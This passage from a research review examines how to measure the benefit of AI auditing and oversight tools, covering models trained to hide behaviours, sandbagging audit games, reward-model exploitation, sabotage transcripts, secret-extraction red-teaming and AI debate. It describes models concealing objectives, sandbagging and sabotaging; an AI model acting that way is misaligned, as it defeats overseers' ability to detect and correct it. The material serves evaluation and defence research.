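The hardening used probing prompts and prefills, but no user sampling, raw text completion or white-box tools. This is realistic in one respect. Because developers mostly train on a model's outputs, the model could learn to give innocent answers without learning to disguise its activations.

The choice still affects the size of the gain. Before hardening, document-trained targets confessed on about half of the test prompts. At that rate, five independent questions would produce at least one confession 97% of the time, so a tool could add little. An uplift figure from AuditBench therefore applies to models that conceal their behaviour from questioners, and a developer should say so when quoting it.

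One-sided hardening skews comparisons between tools in favour of the methods it left out. This makes the white-box results more disappointing, since the black-box tools won despite that disadvantage. It also favours text completion and user sampling over ordinary chat, so part of their advantage may come from avoiding the one format in which the target was trained to be careful. The hardening did cover prefilling, but the version with an auxiliary model still gained 16 points.

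The hardening may have partly affected the white-box tools too. Three of them read activations while the target processed questions about its secrets, the kind of prompt the hardening had trained it to handle differently. Reading activations on unrelated text would avoid this. A more complete benchmark would report uplift separately for targets with no hardening, targets hardened against questioning, and targets hardened against the tool under test.

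### Whether the targets are sound

An agent cannot find a behaviour that hardly ever appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which use Qwen3 14B, against two criteria set in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower confidence limit on its lead over ordinary Qwen3 had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven models met both criteria.

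The main AuditBench results use the Llama models, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did. Meeting that standard is easier than meeting the one the six Qwen models failed. If some of the Llama models also show their behaviour only occasionally, no tool could reach 100%, and the measured gains would be smaller than on models that show it consistently.

Training can also damage a target in ways that change which tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method while keeping their hidden rules. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, the lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. A tool that fails on damaged targets might therefore do better on a normal model.

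Sheshadri and colleagues found a serious data error in their first release, which had taught many of the KTO targets to continue past the end of their replies and invent the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. Three retrained targets kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, although they sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic.

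The correction complicates comparisons with later tools. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their add-on, 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool, apparently on the original targets. Text completion with an auxiliary model reaches 58.0% on the corrected targets. The add-on's 6-point lead could shrink to 1 point or grow, depending on its score on them.

### Stronger agents

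Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when AuditBench came out, and a more capable agent could change the ranking. It might use tools more persistently and form better hypotheses. This would narrow the tool-to-agent gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect, and increase the uplift from a good tool. It might also write 100 varied chat prompts without being told to, which would reduce the uplift by raising the baseline and making the auxiliary model less useful.

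Published results do not show which effect is larger. Shenoy and colleagues kept the standard agent so that they could compare their score with earlier ones. The earlier *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to an agent's success, but it tested them on a single target with a hidden objective. The white-box tools did less well across 56 targets, possibly because of the different agent, the different tools or the wider range of behaviours.

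The CHIVE test described earlier provides the nearest evidence from stronger agents. Activation-reading tools helped none of the three more capable agents and made one of them worse, so a more capable agent can still be distracted. Karvonen and colleagues also found no uplift when they repeated the test on a second target model, Qwen3 8B, so the result does not depend on one unusual target. But their agents had to predict the effect of editing a prompt rather than search for a planted secret, and the study included no equivalent of AuditBench's auxiliary-model tools. Whether those tools would keep their lead with a stronger investigator remains untested.

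## Human experts with and without tools

A developer can restart an investigator agent with no memory of earlier runs, which makes it a convenient test subject. Human experts remember what they find, improve with practice and usually know whether they have the tool. Studies of people therefore need more safeguards than studies of agents, and they cost much more to repeat.

### What a fair expert baseline needs

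Small groups can differ a lot even with random assignment. If 6 of 20 participants are outstanding red-teamers, random assignment will put at least 5 of them in the same group 14% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring people's expertise and experience with AI first, then randomising separately within each level.

Both groups also need the same hours, the same hourly pay and the same bonus for each confirmed failure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may change performance dramatically. Searching by hand can be tedious, so weak incentives might lower the control group's results more than the tool group's.

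One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices may gain little from generative AI but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A safety tool's uplift can likewise differ between the first day and a month later. If researchers train one group to use the tool, they should give the other group as much time to practise its own methods.

Participants know whether they have the tool, so researchers can't blind them as they would in a drug trial, and people who expect the tool to help may work differently. Researchers can still blind the graders. The trial guidelines recommend removing identifying details from the submissions, shuffling them and using graders with no other role in the study. If the tool writes reports in a recognisable style, someone may have to rewrite all the reports in a common format.

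Finding enough people is the hardest requirement to meet. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and using a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, a study needs roughly 170 to 300 people per group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total. With two groups of 55, a study has that same chance only if the effect is at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

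*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a trial run with volunteers, that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power. That is sensible for a prototype, since watching five people struggle with a tool can show its developer what to fix. But the claim that experts find more failures with a tool is quantitative, and a study of five people can rarely support it.

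### Why an expert cannot search twice

Researchers can't measure a tool's uplift by having one expert search the same model for a hidden flaw twice, first without the tool and then with it. If the expert fails to find the flaw in a day and then finds it in an hour with the tool, much of the progress may have come from ruling out wrong ideas during the first search. If the expert finds the flaw in the first search, the second tests only memory.

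Using separate groups avoids the problem but requires many people, because experts differ so much in skill. In a crossover design, each expert works once with the tool and once without it, on two different models. Researchers randomise the order and also which model goes with the tool, so that neither practice nor an easier model favours one condition. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's two scores:

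participants in a crossover / participants in separate groups = (1 − ρ)/2

If ρ is 0.6, a crossover with 40 people is as precise as separate groups with 200 people in total. Each person in the crossover does two searches, so total working time falls by 60%.

The main weakness of a crossover is carry-over. A red-teamer might learn from a tool that a certain style of role-play works, then use that style without the tool. This raises the baseline for people who had the tool first, and randomising the order does not remove the effect. Separate groups are therefore safer for tools that teach techniques. A crossover suits tools whose help mostly ends when people stop using them, such as a display of a model's activations.

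Always putting the session without the tool first is worse than either design. In a user study for *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 practitioners spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts without the tool, then 10 minutes with an older automated red-teaming method, then 30 minutes with the full tool. This order suited the researchers' purpose, which was to learn how to support red-teamers, but it could not measure uplift because participants had already practised by the last session and had three times as long to complete it.

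### A game with four teams

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known example in 2025. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their model had learned to exploit known biases in a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. They had also trained it not to reveal this objective.

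Three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the training data, while the successful teams relied heavily on samples of it. Lack of access to the data is a likely explanation for the failure, but the comparison is very weak. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the team without the data 25% of the time. That team might also have had less skill, worse luck or less access of some other kind. Even if three teams had the data, three didn't, and three of the six failed, the failures would be exactly the three teams without the data 5% of the time by chance.

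The game shows even less about particular tools. The teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. To estimate what the interpretability tools added, the researchers would have needed several teams with the data but without those tools. They would also have needed new participants for each repeat of the game, since anyone who has read about the model knows the answer.

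### Detections and false accusations

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one task. The team gave two of the three benign models harmless but odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to provoke false accusations.

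In phase one, the blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes trained to detect deception. In phase two, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
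| Oak | Sandbags on a hacking task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two, but it caught only one of the two sandbagging models each time. It improved by dropping its accusation against Maple, which reduced its false accusations from three to two.

Counting only detections would reward a team for accusing every model. Such a team would have caught both sandbagging models but classified only two of the five models correctly, the same total as the blue team in phase two. A team that accused no models would have classified three correctly but missed both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues therefore required the blue team to catch every sandbagging model without accusing a benign one, and to support its accusations with understandable evidence.

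False accusations matter even more outside a game, where most models may be sound. If a share *s* of models have the flaw, an auditor detects a share *d* of those and wrongly accuses a share *f* of the rest, then

share of accusations that are correct = *ds* / (*ds* + *f*(1 − *s*))

With *s* = 1%, *d* = 90% and *f* = 10%, only 8% of accusations are correct. Halving *f* would nearly double that share, while raising *d* to 100% would barely change it.

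The two phases don't isolate the value of fine-tuning, because the same people had already studied the same models for 160 hours. A second team with 80 extra hours but no permission to fine-tune would have been a suitable control. But there is direct evidence that fine-tuning helped with Cedar. Training Cedar on a single correct example raised its test scores sharply, which convinced the blue team that the model had been hiding its abilities.

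Fine-tuning also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so the team remained suspicious of Baobab even though it was benign. The team ran out of time to fine-tune Oak on the hacking task. Taylor and colleagues later found that this would have raised Oak's score by 35 points. But they caution that success after learning the answers is not strong evidence that the team could have won.

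Like AI agents, human experts can fail to benefit from a useful tool. In phase one, the probes consistently gave Cedar high deception scores, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The game's rules probably affected the stated probabilities too. The team could win only by giving each sandbagging model at least 90%, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Scoring by average squared error would remove that incentive, because it rewards honest probabilities. On that measure, where lower is better, the team improved from 0.63 to 0.45, but giving every model 50% would have scored 0.25.

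### A trial design to copy

A trial described in the UK AI Security Institute's trends report is a better model for measuring uplift, although it measured a risk rather than the value of a safety tool. People without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

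Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the result does not mean AI users were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the odds ratio would imply a success rate of 54% with AI, with an interval from 41% to 66%. If 5% had succeeded, the same odds ratio would imply about 20%.

The control group had a realistic alternative, and the outcome was a usable piece of work instead of a quiz score. The institute scores AI-written protocols on a ten-point scale. A protocol that scores below five lacks an essential component. The institute also tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid.

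An equivalent trial of an auditing tool would randomly assign experienced auditors to two groups. Both groups would keep their usual methods, including a general-purpose AI agent, and one group would also get the tool. The auditors would examine models with and without planted flaws, and blinded judges would score their reports. Researchers would report the share of flaws found and the share of sound models wrongly flagged as flawed.

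Such a trial would take a lot of auditors' time. Suppose each auditor examines one flawed model and the tool raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. Researchers would need about 97 auditors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. At 32 hours per model, the average in phase one of the sandbagging game, the searches would take about 6,200 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. Including models without flaws would add to that time.

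### The closest existing trial

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports the most comparable test of a tool that helps people search for failures. In the study, 71 auditors attacked AI shopping assistants with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested prompts, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted reports. The average attack success rate rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them, a gain of 10.2 percentage points, or a ratio of 3.6.

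The control condition used the same audit workflow without the agents, so the workflow can't explain the gain. But the comparison switched all three agents on or off together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. It also doesn't show what the auditors would have achieved with an ordinary chatbot, which many red-teamers would now use anyway. Each auditor also worked in both conditions, so ideas from one could carry over into the other.

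The agents changed the success rate and also led auditors to try a wider range of attacks, though their suggestions sometimes narrowed what auditors tried next. Auditors also often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with few changes. A trial that counted failures from such reports without an independent check would partly measure how readily the agents report failures.

### People against automated red-teaming

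*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of manual and automated attacks. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a platform where people try to extract secrets from protected language models. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

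The users chose their own methods, so the difference in success rates does not measure uplift. People who can write an attack script may be more skilled or more determined than those who work manually. Mulla and colleagues also based their first labels partly on volume, counting sessions of 10 or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who gave up after five prompts would usually count as a manual failure. The difference is less likely to come from automated users choosing easier challenges, because automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although some of those results are based on very few automated users.

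Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 queries, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. If each query cost one cent, for example, an automated session would cost $4.73 and a manual one 8 cents. Saving three minutes of a tester's time at $100 an hour would more than cover the difference.

Manual attacks can look faster or slower than automated ones depending on whether solving times are compared by median or mean. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes. This gap partly reflects selection, because few people write a script for a problem they can solve in a minute. On one challenge, the medians were 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with automation, but the means were 321 hours and 0.6 hours. Times were measured from a user's first attempt to the successful one, so a few people who returned weeks later could dominate the mean.

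Similar caution applies to Dawson and colleagues' comparison of AI agents with human users. On a challenge called "bear4", people took 41.6 hours on average, while the agents took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. "Bear4" is also one of the Crucible challenges, so the human figure probably includes nights, weekends and other breaks. The agents were still much faster, but a fair ratio would count only the hours people spent actively working.

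Automation and people were good at different things. One script tried to get a language model to reveal a hidden database table called "concessions". It failed 613 times, then succeeded with a request that misspelled the name as "confessions". On another challenge, a person got a secret string on the twelfth attempt by asking the model for the answer to a riddle. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should look for promising ideas and use automation to test variations. But all the challenges had a fixed goal, so the study can't show which approach would find more kinds of unexpected failure.

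The choice of human baseline can matter as much as the choice of tool. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open competitions attract many beginners, so comparing automation with the average participant can make human red-teaming look weaker than it is. The study described earlier avoided this problem by comparing an automated tool with three experts at an equal query budget, but three people are too few to represent experts in general.

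### When users misjudge their own gain

Experts can badly misjudge how much a tool helped them, though asking them would be far cheaper than running a trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen software developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

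The developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original group now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new group took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

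METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that would have gained the most from AI. Red-teamers who rely on AI may be just as reluctant to join an unaided control group, which is a practical reason to let both groups use a general-purpose agent.

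In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks that are quick to do but not very important. A red-teaming tool could create the same gap if it helped experts produce many minor findings that they would otherwise have sensibly ignored.

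## Assisted reviewers against the human alone and the AI alone

The AI behind an oversight tool can often do the whole job itself. The fact-checking assistant described earlier, for example, can give its own verdict. Comparing assisted reviewers with unassisted ones shows whether the AI helped, but not whether the assisted reviewers did better than the AI alone.

### Three baselines

A study of an oversight tool needs at least three baselines: the human alone, the AI alone, and a human who always accepts the AI's answer. The last two often have the same accuracy, but they can differ if the reviewer sees only one answer while the AI alone can answer many times and take the most common result.

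In an invented example, an AI answers 100 questions and shows a reviewer 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| | Correct where the AI's answer is right | Correct where it is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 55 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 65 |
| Human with the AI's answer | 72 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 75 |
| Human who always accepts | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| AI alone, most common of many tries | 79 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 84 |

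The developer could truthfully report a gain of 10 points over the human alone. But the assisted reviewers did 5 points worse than if they had accepted every answer, and 9 points worse than the AI alone. They corrected only 3 of the AI's 20 mistakes, although they would have got 10 of those 20 questions right by themselves. This is over-reliance, trusting the AI when it is wrong.

If the AI is right on a share *a* of questions, and the reviewer accepts a share *r* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, then

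reviewer's accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

The reviewer beats always accepting only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × (1 − *r*). If the AI is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who rejects 10% of its right answers has to correct more than 40% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer would do worse than always accepting, even if they corrected every mistake.

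### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' *g*, a difference measured in standard deviations.

| Combination compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
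|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues cite another team's results on two tasks, in both of which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI alone was still more accurate. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

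Results varied widely around these averages. Tasks that involved choosing between options, as most reviewing does, showed a loss of 0.27 against the better of the human alone and the AI alone. Tasks that involved creating content showed a gain of 0.19, which was not statistically significant. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Using the higher-scoring baseline also biases the comparison slightly against the combination, because part of the higher score can be luck.

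*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and makes the result less discouraging. Only 10 of the papers had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Compared with the better of human and AI, combinations gained 0.12 with such feedback and lost 0.17 without it, but both intervals included zero. When participants also saw explanations from the AI, combinations gained 0.30 with feedback and lost 0.31 without it.

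Berger and colleagues stress that these are correlations, since none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Reviewers of real AI output rarely find out whether they were right, so the studies without feedback may be the better guide to current oversight. An organisation could provide feedback by mixing in cases with known answers and telling reviewers how they did on them.

### Did people check the AI or just defer to it?

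An early result in AI safety was more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people alone or the model alone. The questions tested factual knowledge or comprehension of long texts. The researchers thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those conversations in *Confirmation bias*. They suggest that participants used a simpler strategy for the factual questions, answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. Participants who ended with a right answer sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

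A person can beat both baselines without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose they know 20% of the answers and guess the rest from four options, for a score of 40%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they will score 76%. The 6-point gain over the model comes entirely from questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong, so it disappears once a newer model answers those questions correctly.

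The message counts do not prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The reading questions showed no such pattern, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that deferring does not explain the gain there.

They then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

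In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Nobody could search the web. Accuracy rose 16 points, from 55% for the human alone to 71% after the conversation, but was still significantly lower than the AI alone, by 4 points.

That loss arose because participants failed to choose the right answer in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the model's original answer was right, but reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong. Those 72 successes overstate how well people checked the model, because in 20 of them the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had found contradictions or pieced together useful information.

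People who read both arguments reached 73%, and the others reached 69%. The planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments, but an exploratory analysis found that they improved accuracy where the model was wrong.

In the second experiment, people had more time and better resources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

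| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Web research alone (10 people) | 73% |
| Web research with the AI's answer | 74% |
| Web research with the AI's answer and suggested questions | 73% |
| Always accepting the AI's answer | 75% |

At 20 minutes per question, the freelancers spent about 1,700 hours on research and still did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The research also made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

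The suggested questions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert. The group without AI was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Its two best members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, so skilled reviewers might show a different pattern.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

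If people add little where the AI is usually right, a team can ask them to review only the cases where it is unsure. Jain and colleagues tried this with their fact-checking assistant. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with the most common verdict. If confidence was above 62%, they kept the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority vote of human raters.

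People decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences this way. On those 280, unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They also tested which parts of the assistant's output helped raters with the 280 doubtful sentences. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in three of the ten conditions.

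| Shown to raters | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Adding the reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. The overall score doesn't show this over-reliance because the two effects nearly cancel out. Search results and quotations improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong.

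The paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, the figure quoted earlier, but its breakdown by verdict is consistent with 67.3%. Search results and quotations therefore probably raised accuracy by 6 points, not 4. This was the only significant gain among nine forms of assistance (*p* = 0.023), and it would not pass a strict correction for nine comparisons.

The best overall result, 91.3%, came from combining the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of raters who saw search results and quotations. Jain and colleagues compared it with the 89.3% from unassisted raters in the earlier, less practised wave. When the researchers ran new assisted and unassisted groups at the same time, the scores were 90.5% and 90.3%, which reduced the apparent gain from 2 points to 0.2. On the doubtful sentences, showing practised raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered their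 accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The assistance may still help beginners, since the ten original groups also worked at the same time. But every form of assistance slowed raters, so a test with equal working time would have been less favourable to it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the routing idea on 1,886 items from nine collections, including science questions, long documents and transcripts of AI systems that might be deceiving someone. The researchers dropped one collection that the AI had nearly solved and set aside part of the rest for tuning, which left 952 items for the main test. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of them and the human majority on 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%.

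That gain of 0.4 points is about four items. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result neither establishes a benefit nor rules one out. Even perfect routing would have added only 8.9 points, because the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items. The AI's confidence was also poor at identifying those items, and on the deception transcripts it was no better than chance. A routing rule that works for fact-checking may therefore fail on the tasks that matter most for safety.

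The researchers also tested assistance on the 122 items where the AI was least confident. Individual accuracy was 28.4% without assistance and 38.3% for people who saw the AI's two most likely answers. A developer could advertise this as a 10-point gain, even though assisted people scored only 0.6 points higher than the AI alone, at 37.7%. Participants could also consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so the 28.4% does not measure accuracy without any AI.

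Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but only by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. The evidence for over-reliance is weaker here than in the fact-checking study, where people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did clearly worse when the AI was wrong.

Another form of assistance split each question into smaller ones and sent the uncertain parts to people. By majority vote, it got none of the 17 deception transcripts right. The AI had generated smaller questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

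### A trial of court review

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. In debt cases, someone has to check that the claim meets legal requirements, such as proof of who owns the debt. The researchers built an assistant that gives a verdict on each of seven requirements and links each verdict to passages in the case files.

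Sixty-six law students were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant and had up to ten minutes per case. Across 204 case reviews in each group, assisted students were 5.3 points more accurate and 25.9% faster than unassisted students.

Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was 88.4% for students alone, 92.7% for the assistant alone and 93.7% for the two together. The assistant could therefore have produced about four-fifths of the accuracy gain by itself. The combination beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but Worledge and colleagues have not shown that this advantage is statistically significant. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but their net advantage over it was only about 14 of 1,428 decisions, so they must also have overruled it dozens of times when it was right.

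A reviewer who approved everything would have done just as well on average accuracy, because only 89 of the 1,428 decisions involved a defect. The error counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Reviewer | Average accuracy | Defects missed | Sound requirements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 88.4% | 22 of 89 | About 145 |
| Student with assistant | 93.7% | 14 of 89 | About 75 |
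| Approves everything | 93.8% | 89 of 89 | 0 |

The assistant mainly reduced false alarms, though students also missed fewer defects with its help. Approving everything is close to what the court had been doing. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Court staff have about four minutes per case and no standard checklist, so the assistant might help them more than it helped the students, though experienced staff may benefit less.

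### When the AI is the thing being checked

Some would object that the AI alone is an unfair baseline for oversight. If people are reviewing a model because it might be deceptive, its accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't justify letting it approve its own work. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise accept the human alone as a useful baseline where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values. In courts, for example, the default-judgment assistant is designed so that staff and judges make the final decision.

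The objection is a good reason not to replace reviewers just because the AI scores higher, but it does not justify leaving out the AI's score. If reviewers do worse than someone who accepts everything, their mistaken rejections outnumber their corrections, and a team needs to know that before relying on the reviewers. Review may still be worthwhile if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. In the conversations with GPT-3.5, people lost about 1.4 right answers for every wrong one they corrected, so review would be worthwhile if a missed error did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

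The objection is also weaker when the AI judge is not the AI being judged. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge transcripts of other models, so its score is a fair baseline for people judging the same transcripts. In one of the three deception collections, people got 50 of 60 right and GPT-5-mini got 49. In another, where an agent might have been secretly sabotaging its task, people scored 42.2% and GPT-5-mini scored 57.8%. About two-thirds of those transcripts did contain sabotage, so calling every transcript suspicious would have scored higher than both.

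Oversight is meant to catch the AI's errors, so reviewers' accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong measures it more closely than their overall accuracy does. A reviewer who always accepts the AI's answer scores zero on this measure, however accurate the AI is overall. The measure also reveals harm that an average can hide. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants were right on 37.5% of the questions that the model had originally got wrong, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

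Accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong can mislead on its own. If each question has two possible answers, a reviewer who always rejects the AI's answer will get all of these questions right. Researchers should therefore also report accuracy on the questions the AI got right. They should report both figures for unassisted people as well, because the questions an AI gets wrong are often hard for everyone.

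Most of the errors in these studies were honest mistakes. Recchia and colleagues note that many of their successful participants caught the model contradicting itself, which a competent deceiver would avoid. Reviewers who catch 40% of a model's honest mistakes may therefore catch a much smaller share of its deliberate ones.

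## Debate and its control conditions

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. A reviewer questioning a single AI has to spot its errors and contradictions unaided, but in debate a second AI does much of that work. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lying would be a losing strategy because an equally capable opponent could find the lie and explain it in terms the judge can check. Developers could then train models to be truthful by training them to win debates.

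Most experiments have left out the training. Researchers prompt two copies of a model to defend opposite answers, show the judge the transcript and measure how often the judge picks the right one. They usually compare this accuracy with one or more of four control conditions.

| Control condition | What the judge gets | What debate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and the possible answers | Information, comparison and rebuttal |
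| Consultancy | One adviser's case for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time | The case for the other answer, and rebuttal |
| Open consultancy | One adviser's case for the answer it picked | An opponent who may expose the adviser's mistakes |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, from advisers who never see each other's arguments | Rebuttal |

### An adviser who is right 75% of the time

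In open consultancy, an AI adviser chooses which of two answers to defend. Suppose it picks the right one 75% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it then scores 75%. In consultancy, the experimenters make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, so the same judge scores 50%. If judges score 70% after debates on the same questions, debate is 20 points better than consultancy and 5 points worse than open consultancy.

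Most judges don't agree every time. The earlier formula for assisted reviewers applies here too, with *a* as the share of questions the adviser gets right, *r* as the share of right advice the judge accepts and *c* as the share of wrong advice the judge rejects. Consultancy sets *a* to 0.5, so

open consultancy accuracy − consultancy accuracy = (*a* − 0.5) × (*r* − *c*)

| Judge | Accepts right advice | Rejects wrong advice | Consultancy | Open consultancy |
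|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Mostly agrees | 90% | 40% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Equally good at both | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Consultancy is therefore an especially weak control when judges tend to agree with whatever they hear.

### The experiments of 2024

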